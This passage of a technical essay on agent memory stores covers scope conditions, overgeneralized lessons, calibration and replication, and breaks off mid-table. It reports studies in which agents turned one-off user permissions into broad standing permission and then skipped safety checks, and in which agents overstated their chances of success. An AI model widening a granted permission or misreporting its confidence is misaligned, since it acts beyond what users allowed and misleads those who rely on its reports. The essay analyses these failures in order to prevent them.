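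Even an unbroken and accurate provenance chain can end in a false statement. Joshi writes, "Provenance establishes source support, not external truth." For example, Eywa can faithfully preserve a user's false or sarcastic statement.

The test lesson could have the same flaw. Suppose driver 4.1 has a bug and reports a deadlock whenever a query takes too long. The agent copied the message from the log correctly, and every field in the provenance table is accurate, but the tests were only slow. Anyone who traces the lesson to its source will find the same false message. To discover the mistake, somebody would have to run the tests in parallel again and look at the locks in the database itself.

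## Stating the conditions under which a lesson holds

The test lesson's provenance shows that it came from one repository, with driver 4.1 and a two-core machine. A team with driver 5.0 and sixteen cores also needs the entry to state scope conditions, so that the team can work out whether the lesson applies to its own machine.

### Scope conditions and visibility

The word "scope" can mislead here because in access control it often means who may read an entry. Such permissions, like Tencent's, do not determine where the entry applies.

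Confusing the two does the most damage when an owner shares an entry more widely. Suppose five agents can read the test lesson, and all five use driver 4.1. The owner then opens it to 200 agents, and only the original five still use 4.1. The lesson's conditions haven't changed, but they now fit 2.5% of its readers instead of 100%.

In *Remembering Is Not Enough*, Hao, Cai and colleagues (2026) describe DiscernMem, a system that separates who receives a lesson from when it applies. Each lesson goes to only one role in a team of agents and has one list of conditions for using it and another for avoiding it. In their example, a rule for repairing code applies when the program has a bug but not when the testing environment is broken. The same agent can meet both situations with the same permissions, so its role alone can't determine whether the rule applies.

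Another 2026 system, *Scope Before You Persist*, takes a coarser approach. Hao and colleagues describe it as restricting a lesson to the family of tasks it came from. This would not help the second team, because both teams' test runs belong to the same family.

### How the conditions disappear

An observation has the form "in circumstances C, action A had result B". The lesson drawn from it is often just "do A".

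*The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) formally defines overgeneralization. Let sc(H) be the set of situations in which a history H justifies a lesson, and sc(m) the set that the written memory m claims to cover. The writer has overgeneralized if sc(m) includes situations outside sc(H). A reader overgeneralizes by acting on the memory in a situation that neither set includes.

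In a minimal example, acting without checking is right in context c₀ and harmful everywhere else. An agent that follows the note "in c₀, act" exactly does no harm. If the note is only "act", the same agent acts everywhere, and its rate of harmful actions rises from zero to the share of situations that differ from c₀. For the test lesson, which is open to 200 agents, that share would be 97.5%, even though the advice is still right in its original context.

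To see how often this happens, Liang and colleagues had five Claude models do small coding chores, such as deleting an outdated to-do file. When the agent asked for confirmation, the user objected, for example with "you don't need to keep asking me", and the agent then wrote a note for future sessions. A judge model placed each instruction and note on a five-level scale, from permission for one action on one occasion to general permission for irreversible actions that affect other people. It rated 93.0% of the 599 notes broader than the instruction, by about two levels on average. The exact figure depends on how the judge read the users' objections, some of which could be read as standing permission. Repeated rewriting also removes conditions from lessons, but these notes had lost theirs when the agent first wrote them.

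The researchers then gave the notes to fresh agents in simulated high-stakes tasks, where a check would have revealed a problem. Without memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 skipped the check less than 1% of the time. With the notes, Sonnet skipped it in 66% to 81% of episodes and Opus in 35% to 58%, depending on the set of tasks. The researchers designed these tasks to expose harm, so the rates don't predict how often it would happen in ordinary work.

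Raw transcripts of the same chores also raised the rate, to between 10% and 60%. A transcript includes everything the user said, so here the agents overgeneralized while reading. Keeping the transcript reduces the problem in most cases but does not remove it. Inspecting the notes isn't enough either, because the judge's ratings of how broad the notes were did not consistently predict which ones led to unsafe actions.

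### Lessons drawn from failures

Those notes recorded users' wishes, whereas *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied lessons about how to do a task. Each model received a stream of tasks it had already failed three times. The agent began with an empty memory and could learn only from runs that failed again, without seeing scores, correct answers or a grader's comments. The study covered ten language models, three systems for storing experience and four environments, including household tasks, online shopping and customer service.

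After each update, the agent retried the task that had prompted the update. At intervals, the researchers also froze the memory and tested the agent on tasks from outside the stream. Some retries succeeded, but performance on new tasks rarely showed a lasting gain and sometimes fell. On one set of 27 web tasks, the small model Qwen3.5-4B fell from seven successes to two. There were exceptions, such as Qwen3.5-27B, whose average shopping score rose from 21.6 to 32.2 with one of the systems.

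Three paid annotators then checked updates for four kinds of error by comparing them with the runs they were based on. The ranges below cover eleven combinations of model, system and environment. One update can contain several errors.

| Error | Share of reviewed updates | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Crediting a step that contributed to the failure | 19.7–43.8% | Praising an exhaustive search that used up the agent's allowance of steps |
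| Blaming the wrong cause | 24.6–53.2% | Missing that the agent had opened a similar but wrong category page |
| Losing conditions or gaining certainty | 19.5–35.1% | Turning a rule for one action into a rule for a whole page |
| Giving harmful instructions | 23.0–43.2% | Handing a customer to a human after three failed explanations, with repairs still untried |

The third row is the closest available measure of how often lessons about tasks lose their conditions. It also counts added certainty, so the rate for lost conditions alone could be lower.

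One of its cases comes from WebShop, a simulated online shop where an agent on a results page must click "Back to Search" before it can search again. One agent forgot, got an error, and then clicked the button. Its reflection stated the rule correctly, but the stored lesson told the agent to click the button whenever it was on a results page, and the lesson's applicability field began with "Always". An agent that followed this lesson could never open a product. A field for conditions is therefore not enough if the writer can fill it with a word that doesn't rule out any situation.

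A model can also invent a condition. The rule about three failed explanations came from a single failed episode, and nobody had tested the number three. In a later episode, the agent itself confused the customer by presenting internal function names as menu items. It then counted the customer's confusion towards the limit of three and gave up.

In five set-ups, Zhao and colleagues kept only the lessons that people had verified. Retries of the old tasks improved modestly in all five, but in four of them the final score on new tasks was no better than with no memory. The verified lessons were true but tied to particular steps of the original task. Lessons from successful runs transferred better, though they also came from easier tasks, which the model had already solved in all three attempts.

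### Harm outside the scope

A lesson that is too specific may simply go unused. One that an agent applies in the wrong place can make it fail a task it would otherwise have solved, which researchers call negative transfer. Kim and colleagues looked for such cases among their coding tasks and found three types:

- **Misleading resemblance.** A memory looks relevant but comes from a task with a different structure, and the agent adopts its assumptions. In one case, an agent carried a file-writing routine from the language R into C++.
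- **False confidence from checks.** The agent runs the kind of check that a memory recommends, passes it and stops, without meeting the task's formal requirements.
- **Misapplied good practice.** The agent follows a routine that worked elsewhere, although the new task calls for something else.

Better provenance would not prevent these, because the memory can be an accurate account of a real success.

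*When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much one missing condition can matter. Agents in ALFWorld, a household simulation, were given logs of successful runs that used an older command format. The model Qwen2.5-14B completed 72.4% of 134 tasks without the logs and 20.1% with them. Rewriting 19 of the 877 lines to use the current format raised the rate to 82.1%. Cutting the old logs to about an eighth of their size raised it only to 23.1%, so length was not the main problem. Almost everything in the logs was still correct, but they were not marked as valid for only one version of the interface.

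*STRATA* (Zhu, Li et al., 2026) reports a case in which memory did even more damage. In ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science tasks, an agent without memory could solve the tasks that involved finding a living thing. Hermes, an open-source agent framework with its own memory, scored −100 on those tasks with one model and −80 with another. It had retrieved a procedure for a similar-looking task with an opposite goal and followed it step by step.

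STRATA, the researchers' own system, links entries that describe opposite operations, such as heating and cooling. When an agent retrieves one, it also gets the other, with a warning not to confuse them. Adding these links raised STRATA's average score on ScienceWorld from 78.7 to 96.7. On web tasks, where such opposites are rarer, the gain was only 1.8 points.

The researchers measured the ScienceWorld result on 23 tasks inside STRATA and did not add the links to Hermes. The links also depend on a hand-written list of two pairs, heat/cool and create/delete, and neither obviously covers finding a living thing. Still, the idea suits a shared store. An entry about deadlocks on driver 4.1 should link to the entry about parallel runs passing on driver 5.0, so that agents always retrieve both.

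Average scores can hide this kind of harm. *RecurSciBench* (Xu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) let four systems learn from scientific data tasks and then tested them on new ones. Half of the 24 resulting agent states did worse overall than before, and the same state could improve in one science and decline in another. A team that looked only at the average would not know in which sciences to stop using the memory.

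### Older solutions

Logicians and psychologists worked on this problem long before language models. John McCarthy proposed in *Notes on Formalizing Context* (1993) that a program should reason with statements of the form ist(c, p), meaning that proposition p is true in context c. For the test lesson, c would be "driver 4.1 with two cores" and p "parallel tests deadlock". To use p in another context, the program needs a lifting rule, which states when something true in the first context is also true in the second.

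McCarthy pointed out in *Generality in Artificial Intelligence* (1987) that a critic can usually find a wider context in which a given axiom fails. A list of conditions is therefore never complete, and a knowledge base has to allow for conditions that nobody thought of.

Cyc, a large hand-built knowledge base of everyday facts, put contexts to practical use as microtheories, which are bundles of statements that share assumptions. Microtheories draw on work by McCarthy's student R. V. Guha. Statements must be consistent within a microtheory but not across microtheories, and a specific microtheory can inherit from a more general one. Authors can therefore state a shared assumption once instead of repeating it in every entry. However, a separate microtheory for each combination of conditions would require twenty microtheories to cover just four driver versions and five core counts. For lessons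 with several conditions, it is simpler to attach each condition to the entry, much as Wikidata attaches a year to a population figure.

In psychology, *Constraints on Generality* (Simons, Shoda and Lindsay, 2017) proposed that every empirical paper include a written statement of which people, materials, procedures and settings the researchers expect the result to cover, and why. The researchers also state that they have no reason to think the result depends on anything else, which makes their claim testable. A failed replication inside the stated range counts against the claim, while one outside it shows a limit they had allowed for.

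The list of conditions attached to a lesson would be very long if results depended on every detail of the setting. *Many Labs 2* (Klein et al., 2018) tested whether they do by repeating 28 psychology studies with about 15,000 people in 36 countries and territories. By one statistical test, 11 of the 28 effects varied between samples by more than chance would explain, and most of those were among the largest effects. Of the effects that were near zero overall, only one varied significantly. Whether people took part in a laboratory or online made very little difference. So findings that failed to replicate seldom did so because they held in some places and not in others.

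This counts against explaining away every failure with an untested hidden condition. But the laboratories used shared materials and procedures, so the project varied the people and places much more than the method. Software is more sensitive to changes in conditions, as the 19 outdated lines showed. For agent lessons, it is reasonable to expect that few conditions matter, but that any one of those few can reverse the result.

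### Writing conditions that a program can check

The older solutions and the recent failures suggest a procedure for writing an entry:

1. List the conditions present in the runs behind the lesson, with their actual values. Software can collect most of them from the log.
2. Mark each condition as "believed to matter" or "merely present", and give a reason for each one believed to matter.
3. Write the conditions that matter as predicates, meaning tests that a program can answer with yes or no.
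4. When an agent retrieves the entry, test the predicates against its situation and return "met", "violated" or "unknown".
5. Widen the conditions only after a test outside the old ones.

The test lesson then becomes "Parallel integration tests deadlocked; a serial run passed", with these conditions attached:

| Condition | Value in the runs | Status | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database driver | 4.1 | Believed to matter: it manages the locks | Read the installed version |
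| Processor cores | 2 | Believed to matter: they affect how tests overlap | Ask the operating system |
| Tests use a real database | Yes | Believed to matter: no database, no database locks | Read the test configuration |
| Operating system | Ubuntu 24.04 | Merely present | Ask the operating system |
| Repository | The first team's | Merely present | Read the repository's address |

The second step relies on the agent's judgement, which may be wrong, so the entry also keeps the conditions that were merely present. If the lesson later fails on another operating system, someone can see that all the evidence came from Ubuntu and move the operating system row into the group of conditions that matter. A condition that the writer left out would be much harder to recover.

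Only the conditions believed to matter decide the result. The result is "violated" if any of them fails, "unknown" if none fails but the program cannot check at least one, and "met" if all of them hold. The second team, with driver 5.0 and sixteen cores, gets "violated". Another team with driver 4.1, two cores and a real database gets "met", even if it runs a different operating system, though the store should report that difference. An agent in a sandbox that hides the number of cores gets "unknown".

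Two mistakes would undo this. The first is to treat "unknown" as "met", which makes any lesson with hard-to-check conditions universal. An entry with no conditions, or with "always" as its only condition, should therefore return "unknown" for everybody. The second is to read "violated" as support for the opposite advice. When the driver differs, the deadlock on driver 4.1 is no longer a reason to avoid parallel tests, but it is not evidence that they are safe.

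### Declining to use a lesson

Li (2026), in *CAVE-Mem*, tested a system that declines to use a lesson when its conditions fail. CAVE-Mem answers questions about long conversations and documents. It first produces an ordinary answer, and a stored lesson can then change that answer only if it passes four checks:

- The lesson suits the kind of material. A method for dates in conversations may not work on a novel.
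- It preserves the kind of answer the question asks for, such as a place, a number or a reason.
- The change stays within the retrieved evidence. It may not, for example, introduce a year that the evidence does not support.
- Lessons of this type have helped on other conversations, excluding the one in question.

If no lesson passes all four, the first answer stands. Li calls this abstention and treats it as a normal outcome. Abstention matters because a rule such as "prefer concise answers" helps with questions about places but can ruin an answer about someone's reasons or feelings.

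On LoCoMo, the test of memory for long conversations, CAVE-Mem scored 60.4 on a measure of word overlap with the correct answer. The best competing system scored 54.5, and a system that reused lessons without these checks scored 53.9. All three used GPT-4o-mini as their language model.

Results on two other tests were closer. On NarrativeQA, a set of questions about books and film scripts, CAVE-Mem changed only 16 of 300 answers and raised its own score from 38.7 to 39.4. On the shortest version of HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several documents, its lessons changed no answers, so its 2.2-point lead over the best competitor must come from the underlying search.

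CAVE-Mem's experiments support checking a lesson's conditions before reusing it, most clearly on LoCoMo. They cover only question answering, where a bad lesson spoils one answer. An agent that runs commands can do more damage, but it can also check many conditions more easily, because a driver version, for example, is easier to determine than the intent of a question.

### Scope that is too narrow

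A cautious writer could list every circumstance of the original run as a condition, but each added condition makes reuse less likely. Suppose a typical reader's machine matches any given condition with probability 0.8, and the matches are independent. An entry with two conditions then applies 64% of the time, and an entry with ten applies 11% of the time. The ten-condition entry would almost never mislead anyone, but agents would have to rediscover the lesson in the other 89% of cases.

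The experiments contain several versions of this error. Zhao and colleagues' verified lessons were correct but too closely tied to their original tasks. In ScienceWorld, Zhang and colleagues found some lessons that were tied to particular objects or procedures and others that were too general. One recommended a heat source for changes of state in general, although some of those tasks require cooling. In CAVE-Mem, Li found that overly strict thresholds blocked useful but rare corrections.

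Kim and colleagues compared task-specific and general lessons. They asked a model to guess the original task from each lesson, and called a lesson task-specific if the guess came close. On three coding benchmarks, agents averaged 0.534 with the most general 30% of lessons and 0.523 with the most task-specific 30%. This small difference favours general lessons, whereas *The Memory Trap* shows general notes doing harm.

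The two results are compatible once we consider what each lesson was about. Many of the useful general lessons described working habits, which apply to most programming tasks. Permission to delete an old file without asking, however, does not extend to making payments. How general a lesson should be depends on its evidence and on how the thing it describes works, so a store's operators should not instruct agents to make every lesson as general as possible.

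### Widening by test

It is usually safer to start by limiting a lesson to conditions close to those observed, provided that the store has a way to widen them. A lesson that starts too narrow leads to repeated work, but later tests can correct it. The harm from one that starts too broad can go unnoticed, as with the team that ran its tests serially and never saw an error.

DiscernMem tests whether a lesson helps by running the whole team of agents on the same task twice, once with only that lesson and once with no lessons. It adds new conditions for using the lesson only after the lesson has helped on a minimum number of different tasks, which may lie outside the current conditions. Adding a condition for avoiding the lesson takes only one use, if a model judges that the use fell outside the lesson's scope and can name the exception.

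When Hao and colleagues removed conditions and roles together, scores fell by 1.75 points on planning tasks and 1.15 points on programming tasks. These drops are modest, and the test does not show how much the conditions alone contributed.

The system never removes an avoidance condition, and such a condition always overrides the conditions for use. The researchers acknowledge this flaw. If a model writes "avoid on multi-core machines" when it should have written "avoid with driver 5.0", later successes can never correct the mistake. A store should instead link every avoidance condition to the run that prompted it and let agents retest the condition.

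Widening also requires somebody to go outside the scope on purpose. If every agent obeys "violated", no new evidence arrives and the first writer's guess about what matters becomes permanent. The store can make this easier by showing which combinations nobody has tried. For parallel runs of the integration tests, the record so far is:

| | 2 cores | 16 cores |
|---|---|---|
| Driver 4.1 | Deadlocked | Not tried |
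| Driver 5.0 | Not tried | Passed |

Suppose a third team has driver 4.1 and sixteen cores. The entry returns "violated" because the core count doesn't match, so the team runs its tests in parallel on a disposable copy of the database, and the tests deadlock. The store can now change the condition from "2 cores" to "2 or 16 cores". It can't yet drop the condition, although the entry could reasonably include eight cores if it labels that as a guess. The new run shows that sixteen cores alone do not prevent the deadlock, which makes the driver the more likely cause.

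If the tests had passed instead, the condition would have stayed at two cores, with better evidence for it. Either way, a team with driver 5.0 and two cores would be the first to try that combination.

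## Setting confidence and raising it by repeated tests

A team can use the scope conditions to work out whether the test lesson covers its machine. It still has to judge how likely the lesson is to be right there, and one deadlock is weak evidence. An entry's confidence is the stated probability that its claim is true within its scope conditions.

### What makes a confidence number checkable

A store's owners need to test many entries to learn whether 80% was a good number, because any single claim is either true or false. If they test a hundred entries marked 80% and about eighty hold up, those entries are well calibrated. The usual summary of calibration is the expected calibration error. To compute it, the owners group entries by stated confidence, find the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share that proved true, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight.

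Calibration alone is a weak requirement. If 70% of a store's entries are true, an agent can assign every entry 70% confidence and be perfectly calibrated. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that such a constant forecast does not help distinguish true claims from false ones.

The Brier score detects this. It is the average squared difference between each entry's stated probability and its outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the claim proved true and 0 if it proved false. Lower scores are better.

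*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) compares two agents that review code. The first gives every submission a 70% chance of being correct. The second gives correct submissions 95% and incorrect ones 30%. If 70% of the submissions are correct, the first agent's Brier score is 0.21 and the second's is 0.03. The second agent is worse calibrated, since the submissions it rates at 95% are always correct and those it rates at 30% never are. It still scores better because it separates correct submissions from incorrect ones perfectly.

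Both measures need a claim that a test can settle, such as "On driver 4.1 with two cores, most parallel runs of the integration tests deadlock." A claim like "Parallel tests may cause problems" is too vague for any test to disprove. The owners also have to set each entry's confidence before testing it and pick the entries at random, because entries that attract complaints are not typical.

### Numbers that only look like confidence

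When a language model states its confidence as a percentage, the figure is usually too high. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), agents reviewed finished attempts at coding tasks and estimated the chance that each had succeeded. GPT-5.2-Codex predicted 73% on average when the true rate was 35%. Gemini 3 Pro predicted 77% when the rate was 22%, and Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 61% when it was 27%. With adversarial prompts, the share of failed attempts that got an estimate of 70% or more fell from 72% to 45%.

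The problem persists in some newer models. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to forecast their success on command-line tasks before starting. All of them were overconfident, by 13 to 41 percentage points, and the small Qwen3.5-9B was the worst.

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that such estimates can still rank cases from more to less likely, but should not be treated as probabilities until they have been adjusted against real outcomes. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) takes this approach, feeding the model's stated confidence into a statistical model along with other features, such as an entry's age, source and consistency, and then calibrating the output.

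Training can also improve the estimates. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) rewarded agents for stating confidence that matched the outcome. The agents became better at predicting early which tasks they would fail, but there was little evidence that they could predict which attempts at the same task would fail.

A retrieval score measures only relevance. "Always run tests serially" matches a query about running tests equally well whether it is true or false.

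A vote count at least depends on other agents' experience, but it would treat the five uninformative reports of serial runs as five confirmations. Counting such reports properly means weighting each one by how much it should change the store's confidence.

### What one test is worth

Suppose a store tracks how often a piece of advice works. The simplest starting point is a uniform prior, which treats every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After s successes in n trials, the estimated rate is (s + 1) / (n + 2).

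| Record | Estimated success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 success in 1 trial | 0.67 | 0.16 to 0.99 |
| 20 successes in 20 trials | 0.95 | 0.84 to 0.999 |

Both records have a raw success rate of 100%, but advice that usually fails could have produced the first. *Memory as Belief* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point by comparing one success in one trial with 97 successes in 100. The raw rates rank the single success higher, but the formula gives it 0.67 and the longer record 0.96.

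The uniform prior assumes that untested advice works half the time on average, which is generous. It also estimates how often advice works, which is different from the chance that a claim is true. If most lessons that agents write are false, a store should give new lessons a much lower starting confidence.

Suppose agents propose 1,000 lessons, of which 100 are true, and a test passes 80% of the true lessons and 20% of the false ones. These numbers are invented, but a store's owners could estimate their own by thoroughly checking a random sample of lessons.

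In the first round, 80 true lessons and 180 false ones pass, so 31% of the 260 that pass are true. When those 260 go through a second, independent test, 64 true and 36 false lessons pass, so 64% are true. A third test would raise this to 88%.

The calculation is shorter with odds, the chance that a lesson is true divided by the chance that it is false. A pass is four times as likely for a true lesson as for a false one, so each pass multiplies the odds by four. Odds of 1 to 9 become 4 to 9 after one pass and 16 to 9 after two. A failure is four times as likely for a false lesson, so it divides the odds by four. A lesson that starts at 10% is therefore back at 10% after one pass and one failure.

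A result can raise confidence only if the opposite result would have lowered it. The five serial runs would pass whether or not the claim is true, so each multiplies the odds by about one. If the store counted each one as a real test, its confidence would wrongly rise from 10% to 99%.

### What repetition revealed in science

The Open Science Collaboration (2015), in *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science*, repeated 100 studies from three psychology journals to see how often their findings held up, using the original materials where possible. Statistically significant results appeared in 97% of the original studies but only 36% of the repeats, and the average effect was half as large in the repeats. The strength of the original evidence predicted whether a result would replicate better than the researchers' experience or expertise did, which is a reason to rate an entry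 more on its tests than on its author's reputation.

The newest large set of results comes from SCORE, a US-funded programme on the credibility of research. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) tested claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. It found that 49% of the papers replicated by the most common criterion, a significant result in the same direction. Across thirteen criteria, the rate ranged from 29% to 75%. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the repeats.

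The repeats were large enough that most should have detected an effect of the original size. Part of the decline was still predictable, because the researchers repeated only positive findings, and a selection of striking results will include some lucky ones. Agents' lessons are selected in a similar way, since an agent tends to write one after something notable happens. The run that inspired a lesson should therefore not count as a test of it.

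These rates show that even a published, peer-reviewed and statistically significant finding may have only about an even chance of passing a second test. The specific rates do not apply to software advice.

SCORE also separated three kinds of checking, which the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) summarises. The table also shows what each would mean in a shared store.

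| Check | In research | Result in SCORE | In a shared store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Same data, same analysis | 74% of 143 papers at least approximately matched | Reread the log and confirm what it records |
| Robustness | Same data, other reasonable analyses | 74% of reanalyses reached the original conclusion | Have another agent draw a lesson from the same log |
| Replicability | New data | 49% of 164 papers | Run the tests again |

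Success on one check was only weakly related to success on the others. Ten agents that reread the deadlock log can rule out a copying mistake, but they still have evidence from only one run.

Predicting which lessons will hold up would take less work than testing them all. In SCORE, groups of people predicted the outcomes of replications correctly 76% to 78% of the time. None of three automated methods did so consistently. The programme began in 2019, so current language models may do better, but a store's owners should measure their accuracy before replacing tests with a model's forecasts.

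### Direct and varied repetition

A direct replication keeps everything as close to the original as possible, while a conceptual replication changes something on purpose. According to *The role of replication studies in ecology*, direct replications mainly test whether the original result was reliable and conceptual ones test how far it extends, with many grades in between. For the test lesson, another parallel run on driver 4.1 with two cores would be a direct replication, and a run with eight cores would be a conceptual one.

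Nosek and Errington (2020) argue in *What is replication?* that this distinction can be a hindrance. They call a study a replication only if any outcome would count as evidence about the earlier claim, so a failure must lower confidence in the claim just as a success would raise it. Many repeats under varied conditions do not qualify, because researchers count a success as support but attribute a failure to the different conditions.

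Sometimes a replication does fail because its conditions differed from the original's. Otto Loewi's experiments on frogs suggested that nerves signal with chemicals, but he and others later failed to repeat his result. Loewi had used winter frogs, and the hearts of summer frogs are much less sensitive to the chemical. Once researchers knew this, further replications supported the claim, revised to account for the season.

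A failed run may reveal that an entry holds only under a condition it doesn't list, such as a particular database setting. To keep this from excusing every failure, the agent should record before each run whether the entry's conditions cover it. If a covered run fails, someone may propose another condition, but confidence in the narrower claim has to come from new runs.

### Why failed uses have to reach the store

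These calculations assume that agents report failures as well as successes. *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* (Nissen, Magidson and colleagues, 2016) models what happens when they don't. In the model, researchers test one claim repeatedly, and each published result moves readers' confidence up or down by the odds rule above. Readers accept the claim as fact if their confidence reaches an upper threshold and reject it if their confidence falls to a lower one. Journals publish every positive result but only some negative ones, and readers do not correct for the unpublished results.

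True claims nearly always became accepted as fact, but many false ones did too. In one case, tests wrongly supported a false claim 5% of the time and missed a true one 40% of the time. Even with a strict threshold, a false claim was likely to be accepted as fact unless negative results were at least 20% as likely to be published as positive ones.

The tipping point for the 80/20 test depends on r, the share of failed uses that agents report. In 100 uses of a false lesson, about 20 seem to succeed and 80 fail. If agents report every success, the store receives 20 successes and 80r failures. Each success multiplies the odds by four and each failure divides them by four, so confidence in the false lesson rises when 80r is less than 20, or when r is below 25%.

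If agents report one failure in ten, the store receives 20 successes and 8 failures. The odds grow by a factor of 4¹², or about 17 million, and the store rates a false lesson as almost certain. A reader who knew that r was 10% could correct for it and would reject the lesson, but a store usually has no way to count unreported failures.

Nissen and colleagues cite a real example from medicine, an analysis of 38 positive and 24 negative antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. Journals published 37 of the positive trials and 8 of the negative ones, but presented 5 of those 8 as positive. A reader of the journals would have counted 42 positive trials and 3 negative ones.

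Demanding more evidence does not solve this. A higher threshold makes a few lucky results matter less, but if the average report pushes confidence the wrong way, confidence will usually cross the higher threshold too. In one version of the model, with a 25% false-positive rate and few negative results published, stricter standards led readers to accept more false claims.

Full reporting is not enough either if the tests are weaker than readers think. When readers assumed a false-positive rate of 5% and the true rate was 25%, false claims could still come to be accepted as facts even if every negative result was published. A store that counts serial runs as tests of the deadlock makes an extreme version of this mistake.

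A store must record failed uses as readily as successful ones. Agents probably won't do this on their own, because an agent that succeeds has a clear result to report, while one that hits a problem may abandon the advice, try something else and run out of time. The software should open a record whenever an agent acts on an entry and close it as "worked", "failed" or "unknown". An entry with 12 successes, 1 failure and 27 unknown outcomes looks much less certain than one with only 12 successes and 1 failure.

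Owners with a limited budget can start by testing the entries they trust most. Nissen and colleagues also tried a version of the model in which negative results became easier to publish as confidence in the claim grew. In many cases this greatly reduced the number of false claims accepted as fact, even when negative results about doubtful claims were rarely published. In a store, this would mean running new tests on entries that are about to receive a high rating.

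### Agent memories that store probabilities

Three systems from 2026 store something like a probability with each memory. The first, BeliefMem, keeps competing explanations. *Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent whose calls to an online service time out. An ordinary memory might store "the service failed", and the agent would then avoid the service and never find out that it works again. BeliefMem also stores the possibility of a temporary limit on requests, so the agent has a reason to retry.

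When new evidence of strength d supports an explanation with probability p, the probability becomes 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d), capped at 0.99. If evidence favours a rival explanation, the old one's probability drops to 0.25.

On ALFWorld, the household simulation, agents completed 59.9% of tasks with BeliefMem, 51.8% when they saw the competing explanations without the probabilities, and 28.7% when the memory kept only the most likely explanation. Most of the gain came from keeping the alternatives. On LoCoMo, the test of memory for long conversations, the scores were 42.4, 28.5 and 22.6 in the same order, so the probabilities added more than the alternatives did.

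The numbers are not calibrated, as Liao and colleagues state in their appendix. A language model assigns the strength of each piece of evidence, and the formula does not account for how often such claims are true. Starting at 0.7, two more reports of strength 0.7 raise an explanation to 0.97, even if both are copies of the first. One contrary report then lowers it to 0.25, however much support it had before. These values are useful for ranking explanations, but a shared store should not present them as confidence.

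BEAM, the system in *Memory as Belief*, estimates whether a memory will help with the current task, not whether it is true, since a true memory can be useless for a given task. BEAM represents each estimate as a range of likely values, which is wide when there is little evidence. To choose memories, it draws a random value from each range and takes the highest. With the two records from the earlier table, the advice with one success would beat the advice with twenty about 9% of the time, so new entries still get some trials.

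BEAM also has a good way to assign credit. When an agent reads several memories and succeeds, the system repeats the task once for each memory, leaving that memory out. If the agent still succeeds, the omitted memory gets little credit. This takes an extra run per memory, but it would have shown that the second team didn't need the advice to run tests serially. Across five benchmarks, BEAM averaged 53.4% with one language model, compared with 49.5% for the best competing memory system and 48.2% with no memory. With another model, BEAM averaged 54.6% and the best competitor 52.1%.

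Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, asked whether the improved results came from updating probabilities. Singh's system, Nous, keeps a probability for each possible value of a fact, such as a person's employer, and updates it with Bayes' rule. On part of LoCoMo, a version that kept only the newest value did just as well. The conversations rarely contained conflicting statements, and Nous treated every statement as equally reliable.

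Singh then wrote 60 scenarios with conflicting or outdated statements and had a language model rate each statement's reliability from its wording. "I think" lowered the rating and "confirmed" raised it. In most scenarios, confident statements were true, but in one group Singh made the true statement sound unsure and the false one sound certain.

| Method | Ordinary scenarios | Reversed scenarios |
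|---|---|---|
| Update probabilities by reliability | 100% | 0% |
| Language model reads every statement | 90% | 17% |
| Keep the newest value | 67% | 42% |
| Keep the most frequent value | 46% | 50% |

Singh designed the ordinary scenarios so that wording tracked truth, which partly explains the perfect score. The results support only the conclusion that updating helps when evidence conflicts and the system can identify which evidence to trust.

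Wording is poor evidence of a claim's reliability, because anyone can write "confirmed". When reliability was rated from wording, false statements in an authoritative style received an average of 0.96. Singh therefore capped each rating at the trust level of the claim's source. In a simulation with four trusted statements and fifty false ones from a source with a trust level of 0.2, the false value always won without the cap and never won with it.

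The protection held for trust levels up to 0.5 and failed above about 0.55. This makes sense, because a source that is right half the time provides no information about a fact with two possible values. The cap also depends on correct trust levels, and it fails if false material passes through a trusted tool and takes on the tool's rating. That is another reason to trace an entry's whole ancestry.

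The cap can also lower accuracy. When true corrections came from a source with a trust level of 0.3, accuracy fell from 100% to 54%. A store can reduce this loss by testing corrections from low-trust sources. If a trusted agent's test confirms the correction, the store can base its confidence on that test instead of on the original source.

### Grades instead of percentages

A confidence value such as 83% is usually more precise than the evidence behind it allows. *Beyond Downstream QA* (2026) measured the confidence values of an agent memory system and found an average error of about 11 percentage points. The error was largest, at 12 points, for material from multiple authors, which makes up most of a shared store. With errors of that size, a difference between 83% and 87% means little.

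Medicine has long used coarser ratings. Under GRADE, a system that many guideline panels use, reviewers rate the certainty of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high and evidence from observational studies at low. Reviewers lower the rating if the studies are prone to bias, have inconsistent or imprecise results, or involve different patients or treatments from those in question, or if some results seem to have gone unpublished. They can raise it for reasons such as a very large effect. The panel has to explain each change, so a doctor who disagrees can see which judgement to dispute.

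A store can borrow the four names, but it should tie each one to a range of probabilities. Otherwise, nobody could check whether "moderate" was right. With the invented 10% starting point and the 80/20 test, the grades could work like this:

| Grade | Probability | Passes minus failures |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | Below 25% | 0 or fewer |
| Low | 25% to 50% | 1 |
| Moderate | 50% to 80% | 2 |
| High | Above 80% | 3 or more |

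Grades are also easier to check than percentages. If the owners test 50 random entries with the same grade, they can estimate the share of that grade's entries that are correct to within about 14 percentage points. That is precise enough to reveal a badly wrong grade. A store with a hundred possible percentages would seldom have 50 entries at any one of them.

The store should still keep the counts behind the grade. Ten passes and eight failures produce the same grade as two passes and no failures, but the mixed record suggests that an unknown condition is affecting the result.

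For the test lesson, limited to driver 4.1 and two cores, the record might develop as follows:

| Event | Effect on the entry | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
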